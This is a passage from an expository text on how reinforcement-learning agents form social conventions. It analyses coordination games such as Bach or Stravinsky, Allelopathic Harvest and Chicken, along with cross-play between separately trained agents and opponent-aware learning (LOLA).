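Two games can produce the same kind of payoff table and still lead learners to different outcomes. In Wolfpack, the other game in Leibo and colleagues' 2017 paper, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near it when it is caught. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemma tables in some settings, but agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

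The researchers attribute this to what is hard to learn in each game. Hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than picking apples, so a larger network helps agents learn the aggressive policy. In Wolfpack, a larger network helps them learn the cooperative policy, because hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Changing the payoffs in a table would not capture these differences in difficulty.

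Something similar could decide between Bach and Stravinsky. Suppose the Bach items lie in the open and the Stravinsky items lie behind a wall. Both agents will probably learn to collect Bach items first. By the time the Stravinsky fan finds a way round the wall, its partner's Bach share may be well above 60 per cent, in which case the fan does best to stay with Bach. Taking turns is harder to learn than either fixed habit because it also requires memory, as it does on the payoff table. Melting Pot allows for this by defining a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions.

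The recovered table also describes finished policies, whereas agents in training face partners that are still changing. Each agent in the 2017 experiments treated the other as part of its environment, so that environment kept changing as the other agent learned. Simple learners on the payoff table have this problem too, but these agents also learned from a store of past experience, by default the last 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes. If a Stravinsky fan judges its partner by the average of such a store, and the partner switches permanently from Stravinsky to Bach, the fan will keep insisting on Stravinsky for about 60 more episodes, until more than 60 per cent of the store shows the partner choosing Bach. With the larger store that the researchers also tried, the delay would be about 600 episodes.

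### Reflexes and learned plans

Some of this coordination may need no learning. Hawkins and Goldstone suggested that people in the Battle of the Exes sort out low-stakes disputes as they arise but form a rule when more is at stake. In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) built simulated robots that could do both and compared them with Hawkins and Goldstone's human pairs.

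The robots' *reactive layer* consists of built-in reflexes that steer them towards rewards and away from each other. For a reward, the rule is:

left wheel speed = 0.3 + right sensor − left sensor

right wheel speed = 0.3 + left sensor − right sensor

The sensors respond more strongly the closer the reward is. If the reward is ahead and to the right, the right sensor might read 0.6 and the left 0.4. The left wheel then turns at 0.5 and the right wheel at 0.1, so the robot swings right, towards the reward.

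An *adaptive layer* above the reflexes is a model-free learner that improves from round to round. It can go for the larger reward, go for the smaller one, or leave the reflexes alone. It goes for one reward by switching off the robot's attraction to the other. The robots can therefore learn a plan for each round without learning how to drive.

The model reached human levels of efficiency and fairness, and the reflexes improved both. The robots relied more on the learned layer when the stakes were higher, as Hawkins and Goldstone's explanation predicts. This shows that a reflex layer and a learned layer are enough to produce the human pattern. It is weaker evidence that people work this way, because Freire and colleagues compared the model with the same data that had led to the explanation. The robots also had a built-in reflex for avoiding collisions, which solves part of the coordination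 problem before any learning starts.

### Meeting a stubborn partner

An agent that does well with its training partner may have learned to coordinate, or it may have learned only that partner's habits. Melting Pot distinguishes these cases by pairing trained agents with bots they did not encounter in training. The agents are not trained further during these tests, so they can adjust only if their policy already includes a way of responding to different partners.

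For the two-player concert game, Agapiou and colleagues trained two Bach fans and two Stravinsky fans together, for a billion steps each. The test partners include bots that always pick the same composer, bots that imperfectly copy the agent's previous choice, and bots that alternate between composers, some after every encounter and some after every third. The table compares a Bach fan's long-run average reward per encounter under two simple rules with the reward from the best possible response. It assumes that both sides commit fully, that the copying bot makes no mistakes and that the agent can't see what its partner is gathering.

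| Partner | Always choose Bach | Repeat partner's last choice | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks Stravinsky | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always picks Bach | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copies the agent's last choice | 3 | 0, 2 or 3, depending on the start | 3 |
| Switches every encounter | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Switches every third encounter | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Neither always insisting nor always giving way does well against every partner. An agent should give way to a stubborn bot but insist on its own preference with a bot that copies it, and it may need several encounters to tell them apart. Watching what the partner gathers makes the choice easier, since the agent can follow a turn-taking bot without predicting its next switch.

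The eight-player tests examine whether a newcomer can join a convention or a group can keep one. In one test, a Bach fan enters a group of seven who all pick Stravinsky, and does best by conforming. In another, the seven switch composer after every second encounter, so the newcomer has to follow a changing convention. Other tests reverse the proportions, with one or three stubborn bots entering a group that trained together, to see whether its convention survives.

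Melting Pot scores each test from 0 to 1, where 0 is usually the score for random play and 1 is usually the score of an agent trained directly against the test bots. On average across the 2022 suite, a standard learning method did better than two more elaborate ones, and agents trained on their own rewards mostly did better than agents trained to maximise the group's reward.

The 2021 tests showed the same weakness in the concert game. For two of the learning methods, agents that shared rewards did about as well in training as agents that didn't, but performed closer to the level of random play with unfamiliar bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that reward-sharing agents learn only to cooperate, which lets defectors exploit them. That explanation fits the Stag Hunt, where they saw the same result, better than Bach or Stravinsky, where giving way to a stubborn partner is the right response.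 Sharing rewards makes a match at either concert worth 2.5 to each agent, which turns the game into pure coordination. Agents trained this way have no reason to hold out for a favourite, so they may rarely meet a partner who does and may never learn how to respond.

The 2021 version also had a default rule that could change the incentives. After an encounter in its matrix games, the agent with the smaller reward left the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps, while the other played on. A Stravinsky fan who matched at Bach would therefore earn 1 less than its partner and then miss a fifth of the episode. The 2022 rules, which remove both agents, are much closer to the payoff table.

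### Newer training methods

More recent learners do well in the two-player version, at least with the partners they trained with. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods over 10 million steps, a hundredth of the training in the 2022 baselines. Its scores are averages from five runs, scaled so that 100 is the top. In the pure coordination game, agents choose among three equally good items.

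| Method | Bach or Stravinsky | Pure coordination |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| HAPPO | 93.6 | 88.7 |
| MAPPO | 86.3 | 53.5 |
| IA2C | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| COMA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO with projection, graph version | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MAPPO with projection, neural version | 88.7 | 99.6 |

In IPPO and IA2C, each agent learns only from its own experience. The other methods add a *centralised critic*, which uses information about all the agents to judge their choices during training. IPPO shares the top score in the concert game but scores near the bottom in pure coordination, so coordination can be hard to learn even without a conflict of interest. Having three options instead of two may matter more, and so may the lack of different tastes to break the tie. The comparison is rough, however. COMA scores 0 in all ten games Zhang and colleagues tested, which suggests that 0 marks the weakest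 method and not a complete failure to match. IA2C's two scores also have identical margins of error, which may be a copying error.

When agents learn at the same time, each reacts to the other's last move, and their combined changes can send them round in circles. Zhang and colleagues' new method, the projection, estimates the part of the combined change that would climb a single shared hill and discards the rest. In the concert game's payoff table, there is nothing to discard. The Bach fan's gain from choosing Bach over Stravinsky is 5*y* − 2 and the Stravinsky fan's is 5*x* − 3, so each responds equally strongly to the other, and both are climbing the same hill, with height 5*xy* − 2*x* − 3*y*. If the projection helps in this game, it must be correcting something that comes from the simulated world or the learning process. The graph version clearly beat plain MAPPO, but the neural version's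 lead of 2.4 points is well within its margin of error of 12.2.

An average score also can't distinguish a pair that always chooses Bach from a pair that takes turns. Scores from the end of training don't show how a player from either pair would act with a partner trained separately.

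## How does a population of learners settle on one convention?

A pair can settle on a concert after one lucky match. In a population, many agents have to come round to the same option, and each can leave most of the work to the others. Köster and colleagues studied how this happens in Allelopathic Harvest, a simulated field in which 24 agents eat and replant berries. (Allelopathy is the effect that plants have on the growth of their neighbours.)

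### A field that rewards agreement

The field has 685 berry plants in five colours, with 137 of each colour at the start of an episode, all unripe. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it, and the plant then has to ripen again. An agent can also fire a planting beam that changes an unripe plant to another colour, but this earns no reward. In most experiments, an agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

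Each plant ripens faster when more plants share its colour, and its ripening speed rises more than proportionally. Everyone can therefore eat far more in a field of one colour, a *monoculture*, than in a mixed one, but there is conflict over which colour to plant. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, long enough for the benefits of replanting to outweigh the work.

Each agent sees only a small area around it. Agents take on the colour they last planted, so others nearby can see what they support. They can also zap a rival, which removes it from the field for 200 steps. Every agent has its own neural network, which starts with random settings and learns only from that agent's experience.

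Köster and colleagues give the ripening probability per step as 0.0000025*b* + 0.000009*b*³, where *b* is the number of berries of that colour. This cannot be right if *b* is a raw count, because the 137 plants of each colour at the start would give a "probability" of about 23. The error seems to be in the second term, because two later versions of the game simply multiply the raw count by a constant. The constant is 0.0000025 in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) and 0.000005 in the 2021 version of Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues).

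Ripening is clearly meant to speed up slowly at first, then steeply, as a colour's share of the field grows. The calculations below use a simple *cube rule*, in which a colour's probability of ripening is proportional to the cube of its share, so a colour that fills half the field ripens at an eighth of full speed.

### Is it Bach or Stravinsky?

Köster and colleagues say that with two groups, two colours and an even start, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky, except that agents must learn policies to carry out their choices. They don't derive a payoff table, but a rough one supports their claim.

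Suppose the groups are equal in size, and each acts as a single player that decides the colour of half the field. Agents eat everything that ripens, and each group eats only its favourite colour when both are growing. The amount one agent eats in a monoculture counts as one berry, worth 2 to agents who prefer that colour and 1 to everyone else. If the groups plant different colours, each agent eats an eighth of a berry of its favourite colour, worth 0.25.

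| | Green fans plant red | Green fans plant green |
|---|---|---|
| Red fans plant red | 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Red fans plant green | 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 2 |

This is a Bach or Stravinsky game only because the ripening curve is steep. If ripening were proportional to a colour's share, as in the later versions, a divided field would give each agent half a berry of its favourite colour, worth 1. A group would also get 1 by giving way, so it would have no reason to do so.

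The table also treats each group as one player. In the simulation, 24 agents choose separately, and any of them can eat while the others plant, an option the concert-goers don't have.

Köster and colleagues don't report running the case they describe. Their two-group experiments had 16 agents in one group and 8 in the other. The Melting Pot version that Agapiou and colleagues describe has eight agents who prefer red and eight who prefer green, but it also has three colours and the gentler ripening rule. The equivalence is therefore an argument about incentives, and the experiments test a larger, more complicated game that resembles the concert game.

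### Why a monoculture lasts

Köster and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no agent gains by being the only one to stop supporting a monoculture. The proof assumes that *F*(*x*), the ripening probability of a colour that fills a share *x* of the field, rises more and more steeply as *x* grows. It also assumes that a lone deviator can convert only a small share *d* of the field and values its favourite berry *t* times as much as the dominant one.

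An agent whose favourite already fills the field has nothing to gain by replanting. If it has another favourite, that is the best colour for it to plant. The new berries ripen with probability *F*(*d*) and are worth *t* each, while the ripening probability of the dominant colour falls from *F*(1) to *F*(1 − *d*). On this comparison, deviating does not pay as long as

*t* < [*F*(1) − *F*(1 − *d*)] / *F*(*d*).

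Suppose one agent in 24 converts 1/24 of the field to its favourite colour, and ripening follows the cube rule. The dominant colour then loses 1 − (23/24)³ = 1,657/13,824 of its full speed, while the favourite ripens at only (1/24)³ = 1/13,824 of full speed. The agent therefore gains only if its favourite is worth more than 1,657 times as much as the dominant colour. In most of the experiments, it is worth twice as much.

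The exact threshold depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It would drop to about 26 if a linear term supplied a tenth of the ripening probability in a full monoculture, and to about 4, still above 2, if the term supplied half.

The proof also compares ripening probabilities without accounting for the number of plants or who eats the berries. Suppose the deviator eats everything that ripens in its own colour and an equal share of the rest. Under the cube rule, its favourite would then have to be worth about 2,164 times as much for deviating to be worthwhile, so the conclusion still holds.

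A second theorem states that every monoculture is Pareto optimal if the population contains at least two groups with different favourites. This holds only if somebody prefers the monoculture's colour. In most of the experiments, there are four groups and five colours, so nobody prefers the fifth. If that colour filled the field, a switch to red would make the red fans better off and nobody worse off.

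### Measuring how conventional a population is

A field may be mostly red because the agents follow a convention or because many of them prefer red. To separate the two, Köster and colleagues compare the actual mix of colours with the mix expected if every agent planted the colour it prefers. They assume that all agents are equally able to change the field, so the expected share of each colour equals the share of agents that prefer it. The degree of *conventionality* is the distance between the expected and actual mixes.

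They call the actual mix of colours the population's *signature*. A suitable signature must depend on what agents do, stay the same when an agent who only eats joins the population, and take a different extreme value at each group's preferred equilibrium. Colour shares meet all three conditions.

Any measure of distance will do. A simple one is half the sum of the absolute differences between the expected and actual shares. With 16 red fans and 8 green fans, the expected mix is 67 per cent red and 33 per cent green. If every agent chooses red, the distance is 33 percentage points, and if every agent chooses green, it is 67. The all-green outcome counts as more conventional because more agents have given up their favourite, although both outcomes are equally well coordinated.

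An untouched field also gets a positive score. With four equal groups and five colours, if each group planted the colour it prefers, the shares would be 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0 per cent. If nobody plants anything, each colour stays at 20 per cent, which is 20 points away from that mix. The measure therefore needs a check that the agents have been planting. Köster and colleagues present most of their results as colour shares, or as *entropy*, which is high when the colours are evenly mixed and low when one colour dominates.

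### Getting started and finishing the job

To separate the obstacles to a convention, Köster and colleagues varied the starting field and the agents' tastes.

| Starting field | Tastes | Berries eaten | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Most | None |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Most | None, but unequal rewards |
| Five colours, evenly mixed | All prefer yellow | Fewer | Free riding |
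| Five colours, evenly mixed | Four equal groups | Fewest | Starting up and free riding |

When the field started yellow, agents with other favourites quickly learned to stop planting and zapping, and they ate as many berries as a population of yellow fans. Köster and colleagues add, without showing the data, that even a population of only red fans did not seriously try to turn a yellow field red. A population can therefore keep a convention that no member would choose. Every agent would have been better off with a red field, but replanting would first have produced a mixed field, in which few berries ripen.

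In the evenly mixed field, agents face a *start-up problem*, the difficulty of starting collective action when few have joined and early effort may be wasted. Under the cube rule, berries in this field ripen at 0.8 per cent of full speed. An agent that converts another 1/24 of the field to its own colour raises that colour's ripening speed to only about 1.4 per cent, and agents from other groups may soon paint over its work.

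Agents who share a favourite mostly avoid this problem, but they still face a *free-rider problem*. Planting takes up an agent's own time while everybody eats the extra berries, so each agent is tempted to leave the work to others. In these experiments, agents stopped adding to the dominant colour once it filled about 58 per cent of the field, whether or not it was their favourite. Under the cube rule, berries would ripen at only about a fifth of full speed at that share.

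Group size largely determined whether a convention got started. Köster and colleagues varied the number of agents that preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among three other favourite colours. The largest group did little useful planting until it reached a certain size, after which planting rose rapidly until free riding set in. All seven runs with high consumption had a lot of yellow in the field, but a large yellow group did not guarantee success.

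Köster and colleagues count 11 stable states in the five-colour game: the mixed field, five fields dominated by one colour at about 58 per cent, and five full monocultures. They call all 11 states conventions, which seems inconsistent with their own measure, since it is meant to distinguish coordination from a field where each group pursues its own preference.

### How other groups come round

In a longer run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. Each group first learned to plant its own colour. Red spread, with green and yellow as the main alternatives. The blue fans then began to plant red, and the yellow fans later did too, after which yellow collapsed. Total planting fell over time, which suggests that agents were replacing each other's colours less often. Köster and colleagues report similar results from other random starts.

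Once red was common, planting another red berry brought more food than planting a blue one, so the blue fans could learn to plant red without working out that it would win. Each agent that changed colour also made red more rewarding for the rest. The same feedback moves two simple learners towards one concert, but here it has to overcome the temptation to stop planting.

A small group could overcome a numerical disadvantage if its reward for its favourite berry was large enough. In the experiments with 16 agents against 8, the majority got 2 for its favourite and 1 for other berries, and Köster and colleagues raised the minority's reward for its own favourite. At very high values, the minority shifted the field towards its colour. Larger rewards give a learner more reason to keep planting and also a stronger training signal, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

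They also expected a few especially keen members to help a group get started. To test this, they gave three groups of eight the same average reward for their favourite berry. In two groups, every member got 3, while in the third, members got between 2 and 5. Over six runs, the uniform groups generally did better, so under these conditions, giving every member a solid reason to plant helped more than giving a few members a very strong one.

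Brightness could decide the outcome when the groups were equal. Köster and colleagues made one colour at a time brighter than the others, and the bright colour became the common one. They compare this with a focal point, although the cause is different. Schelling's students chose Grand Central because they expected others to think of it. The agents' networks add up visual inputs, so a brighter berry has a larger effect on them. Since all the networks work the same way, the bias favours the same colour in every agent.

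### Zapping and walls

Köster and colleagues found that punishment hindered convergence on a convention. Agents could zap anyone who planted the wrong colour, but one colour came to dominate more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the zapping beam.

Agents in this game may zap to punish, but they can also benefit by zapping whoever is closest to the ripest berries, because a zap removes a competitor for 200 steps. When Köster and colleagues added walls that divided the map into four sections, joined only in the middle, agents had less room to avoid each other and zapped more.

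When agents had no favourite colour, the game became one of pure coordination. These agents produced a less mixed field and earned more than agents with competing tastes. The same comparison would be useful for the concert game because it changes the conflict without changing the skills agents must learn.

### Can habit do all the work?

A *model-based* learner plans using a representation of how the world works, so it can change its behaviour at once if an outcome loses its value. A *model-free* learner has to experience the change repeatedly before its stored values adjust. Köster and colleagues argue that model-free learning alone can build conventions.

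Their examples include rowers who adjust to each other by practice, and people who stay on a social network after it has filled with advertisements. They contrast this with the idea that people first reason their way to a convention and later follow it out of habit. Some people may have come to drive on the left that way, but the agents in the paper start with no convention that could become a habit.

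To see whether the agents could adapt quickly, Köster and colleagues trained 12 neural networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. In each episode, they filled the 24 places by drawing from these networks at random, with replacement. On average, this gives 10 red fans, 6 blue, 4 green and 4 yellow, but in some episodes another colour has the most fans. An agent that noticed this could have chosen a colour to suit each episode, but the agents did not learn to do so. They acted on what had usually been rewarded across many episodes.

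A habit account predicts this, but the test was also difficult. Agents can't see each other's tastes and have to infer them from what others plant within a small window, while the planting is still going on. A planner with the same view might also find it hard to tell which group was largest that day.

The experiments show that a population can reach a shared colour without any agent reasoning about what others know, which is evidence against the view that common knowledge is necessary. They are weaker evidence about how people form conventions, because they included no human players to compare with the agents. The designers also chose the ripening curve so that agents could discover the benefits of replanting and would have a strong incentive to converge.

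The findings are also limited because all the agents used one learning algorithm with one set of learning rates. Several of the detailed histories come from single runs, although repeated runs support the findings about disabled zapping and indifferent agents. The agents' networks also have a memory and receive extra training to tell nearby moments apart, so "habit" here covers more than a fixed response to what an agent sees.

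Learning rates can determine whether a convention appears. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) describes populations of learning cooperators and defectors that sometimes form bands and travel together in one direction. The populations travelled only when the cooperators learned faster than the defectors.

In the same work, the researchers directly tested whether the agents had learned a directional convention. In populations that travelled, 96 per cent of cooperators and 86 per cent of defectors favoured the band's direction, even when the scene was the same on both sides. The researchers also extracted a simple rule from each of 50 sets of travelling agents and replayed it, and the bands still travelled in 49 cases. When the rule was changed to treat left and right alike, no bands travelled. A similar test in the berry field would show whether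 agents had learned to prefer red itself or to support whichever colour was ahead.

### Learning what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether zapping could support a convention if agents learned to agree on when to use it. Their version of the game has 16 agents and three colours. Eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green, and none prefer blue. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts deducts 10 points from the agent and removes it for another 25 steps.

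All agents receive a record of when one agent could have zapped another and whether it did. Each uses this record to train a *classifier*, a program that predicts from an image whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for zapping an agent that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses 0.4 for zapping one that it predicts the group would not. Agents can still zap rivals for their own ends, but they have a reason to follow the group's pattern.

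This magnifies patterns that first arise by chance. If agents happen to zap green planters slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern and reward agents for repeating it, so planting green brings more punishment. Over 20 runs, Vinitsky and colleagues found that the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average. Agents also earned more than the same learners without classifiers, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The total number of zaps barely changed, so the improvement must have come from how agents used their zaps.

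The payoffs in this version do little by themselves to support a monoculture, because ripening is only proportional to a colour's share. Suppose an agent that prefers green converts a sixteenth of a red field to green, eats all the green berries and still gets an equal share of the red ones. It earns about 0.4 per cent more, ignoring the time it spends planting. A small risk of punishment would cancel that gain. Under the steeper cube rule, the agent would lose by deviating even if nobody punished it.

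Some populations settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the population can keep planting it. A blue field is fair only because blue is neither group's favourite, so every agent gets 1 per berry, the same as the losing group gets in a red or green field.

In this game, eating can turn an agent grey, which marks it as a likely free rider. In an early version, agents in a field of nearly one colour had few berries left to replant and so risked turning grey. They learned to avoid this by changing berries to another colour and back. The designers fixed the problem by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over.

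Vinitsky and colleagues tested how much the shared record mattered in a second game, in which agents clean up pollution. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as agents with the full record. Stopping the classifiers' training after a while also helped. When training continued, earnings rose and then fell, perhaps because the classifiers stopped identifying an act as forbidden once agents no longer did it.

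### When the rule comes from outside

*Altared Environments*, a workshop paper, uses the same tastes and three colours but supplies the rule in advance. In one condition, agents can zap freely. In another, a hidden rule makes red the correct colour, so an agent gains 10 points for zapping anyone who isn't red and loses 10 for zapping anyone who is. A third keeps this scoring and adds an "altar", a patch in the middle of the map that shows red berries. Agents who visit it carry an image of the correct colour in memory.

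Agents who could zap freely did not settle on a colour. With either version of the rule, red filled over 95 per cent of the field, well above the 58 per cent at which Köster's agents stopped planting. Agents with the altar earned more and kept punishing free riders, while those with the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing, and several stopped planting or planted other colours.

The altar acts like a public coin that always lands on red. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) develops a general account of this kind, in which social norms emerge through correlated equilibria. But the designers chose between red and green themselves, so neither the altar nor the hidden rule explains how a population makes that choice. A correct zap also earns as much reward as five favourite berries. The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule when enforcement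 is well rewarded, and that displaying the rule where they can see it helps.

An outside rule can also aim for fairness. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained groups of red and blue fans in which half of each group could move only every second turn. They penalised policies that produced unequal rewards for fast and slow agents. The best settings reduced this inequality by 50 to 60 per cent, but in the four fairest cases both kinds of agent lost 44 to 56 per cent of their rewards.

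Their main penalty compares fast agents with slow ones, not red fans with blue fans, so a population could satisfy it while planting only red. To address the conflict in Bach or Stravinsky, a fairness rule would have to account for who gets their favourite.

### Practising on a pointless rule

A punishment convention is harder to learn than a planting convention, because agents must learn both to obey it and to enforce it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) studies this in a foraging game where some berries are poisonous. The harm is delayed, so agents struggle to connect it with what they ate. A taboo helps because the punishment comes much sooner than the illness.

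The researchers then added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. With both taboos, agents learned to enforce and obey them faster and more reliably, even though the second seemed to add only extra punishment. Agents also did better overall in the middle stages of training, but only then, so the result does not mean that a society always gains from more rules.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attribute the result to practice. The pointless rule gives agents more chances to learn how to punish violations, and they can use the same skill to enforce the useful rule. A payoff table would not show this benefit, because it lists "punish" as an action that players already know how to perform.

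A newcomer to such a group can get evidence about its rules from what the others do and what they punish. *NormGym* (2026) tests this in a grid world where an agent joins a community with a hidden norm. The others' behaviour narrows down the possible norms, while punishments show more directly what the community forbids. In the berry field, if nobody eats a certain berry, it could be taboo or nobody may like it. Seeing an agent punished for eating it makes a taboo more likely.

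### Settling who gives way

A population can also coordinate without choosing one option for everybody, as long as each pair knows which of them gives way. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. If one agent insists and the other gives way, the one that insists gets 5 and the other gets −2. If both give way, they get 0 each, and if both insist, they lose 10 each. Each agent sees only who its opponent is before it chooses.

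In most groups, the agents formed a ranking in which each insisted against those below it and gave way to those above. Across 300 groups, Rachum and colleagues counted 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways without a cycle, and 300 random draws from these would produce about 245 different rankings. The observed number is therefore about what we would expect if chance decided which agents ranked highest.

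Identity serves here as an uncorrelated asymmetry, like who made the original call in Oberlin. When Rachum and colleagues made agents misidentify their opponents more often, the dominance relationships weakened. In a Bach or Stravinsky game, the same mechanism could settle whose favourite concert a pair attends without the whole population having to agree on one concert. But the lowest-ranked agent would give way every time.

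The hierarchy is self-enforcing because superiors have learned to insist, so when an agent challenges one, both lose 10. The superior insists out of habit with that opponent and does not have to intend a punishment or recognise a rule.

Rachum and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members by putting trained agents in a group with untrained ones. When two experienced agents joined four beginners, the relationships among the beginners matched those between the agents they had replaced in a median of 80 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The experienced agents had learned only their own relationships, so they could not show two beginners how to treat each other. A likely explanation is that they held firm against some beginners and gave way to others, and the beginners then applied what they had learned when they met each other.

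Like Köster's study, this one uses a single learning algorithm. In preliminary tests with higher learning rates, the rankings were less stable, and agents held a rank for a while before moving to a different one.

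## What happens when agents trained apart have to meet?

Suppose two companies each train a Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan together until the pair reliably meets. The first company's Bach fan then plays with the second company's Stravinsky fan. If each training run is equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, the new partners have learned different conventions half the time. Neither agent is still learning, so a mismatched pair will keep going to different concerts.

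An agent's *self-play* score is its score with the partner it trained with, and its *cross-play* score is its score with partners from other training runs. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, agents in this example average 2.5 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. The cross-play average is barely more than the 1.2 of the mixed equilibrium, although no agent randomises. Longer training would not raise it, because more training only strengthens each agent's existing convention. It would rise if all the runs shared a bias towards the same convention. If nine runs in ten settled on Bach, for example, agents from different runs would match 82 per cent of the time.

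The gap can be much wider in a complicated game. In the card game Hanabi, players share one score of up to 25, see everyone's cards except their own, and rely on each other's hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with a leading method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

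Even a good cross-play score may overstate how well the agents coordinate. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes cross-play between runs of one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. Agents from two companies are more likely to face the second kind.

### Which outcome is fair?

Hanabi players all want the same outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the people who train the agents also disagree about which outcome is best. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues), compares a trained agent to a house buyer in one of Schelling's examples. The buyer's directors have authorised a price of $16,000 and can't meet again for months. That helps the buyer if the seller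 knows about it, unless the seller has already committed to holding out for $19,000.

Stastny and colleagues compare two versions of Bach or Stravinsky. In the first, which has the payoffs used so far, a fair public coin gives each player 2.5 on average, and they argue that any reasonable principle would accept it. They express such principles as *welfare functions*, which score an outcome by the payoffs it gives the players. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs doesn't change the score.

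In the second version, the Bach fan has more at stake:

| | Stravinsky fan goes to Bach | Stravinsky fan goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan goes to Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach fan goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A different arrangement now maximizes each of three common welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the lower payoff, and the Nash function multiplies the payoffs after subtracting what each player gets if they fail to agree, which is 0 here.

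| Arrangement | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Of all coins, the fair one gives the Nash function its highest value. If the coin picks Bach with probability *h*, the function equals (2 + 2*h*)(2 − *h*) = 4 + 2*h*(1 − *h*), which is largest when *h* is one half.

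Welfare functions can still rule out some outcomes. If one match gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second would have a lower total, a wider gap and a smaller payoff for the worse-off player, so no impartial function would rank it higher. But where several principles are defensible, two companies may train their agents on different ones, which Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*. Romero and Zhang's participants had the same problem when one player wanted strict alternation and the other wanted equal earnings.

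The depth of the disagreement depends on whether payoffs can be compared between people. Halving the Bach fan's payoffs makes the second game symmetric, with payoffs of 2, 1 at Bach and 1, 2 at Stravinsky, but changes none of the Bach fan's choices. Someone who thinks payoffs can't be compared between people should therefore treat the two versions alike and toss a fair coin in both. The Nash function gives this result because rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same factor. The other two functions rely on the comparison, and they select opposite concerts.

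### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods that had succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first is *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper of the same name.

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA learner tries to maximise the reward it would get after its partner's next learning step. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable settings of the two policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the players' long-term rewards. LOLA assumes that the partner will change θ₂ by a small step,

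Δθ₂ = η × (slope of *V*₂ with respect to θ₂),

and tries to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The partner's step depends on θ₁ too, so the LOLA learner can choose a policy partly for what it will teach the partner.

The single-round concert game, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, shows the effect. As before, *x* and *y* are the Bach fan's and the Stravinsky fan's probabilities of going to Bach, and an ordinary Bach fan follows the slope 5*y* − 2. LOLA adds a term for the partner's learning:

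5*y* − 2 + 5η(5*x* − 2).

In the added term, 5*x* − 2 is how much the Bach fan gains as the partner shifts towards Bach, and 5 is how strongly the Bach fan's own choice influences that shift.

Suppose both players start at one half and η is 0.2. If only the Bach fan uses LOLA, the Bach fan's slope doubles from 0.5 to 1. The Bach fan moves quickly towards Bach, the Stravinsky fan soon does better by following, and both settle on Bach. But if both use LOLA, the Stravinsky fan moves towards Stravinsky just as quickly. With exact slopes, both end up always insisting on their own favourite, and both get 0. Two ordinary learners following their exact slopes from the same start would at least reach the mixed equilibrium.

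*COLA* (2022) discusses behaviour that researchers call "arrogant", in which each LOLA learner treats its partner as an ordinary learner it can shape and doesn't account for being shaped itself.

LOLA does better in repeated games, where a policy can respond to the previous round. In Foerster and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up informing on each other, while pairs of LOLA learners learned *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

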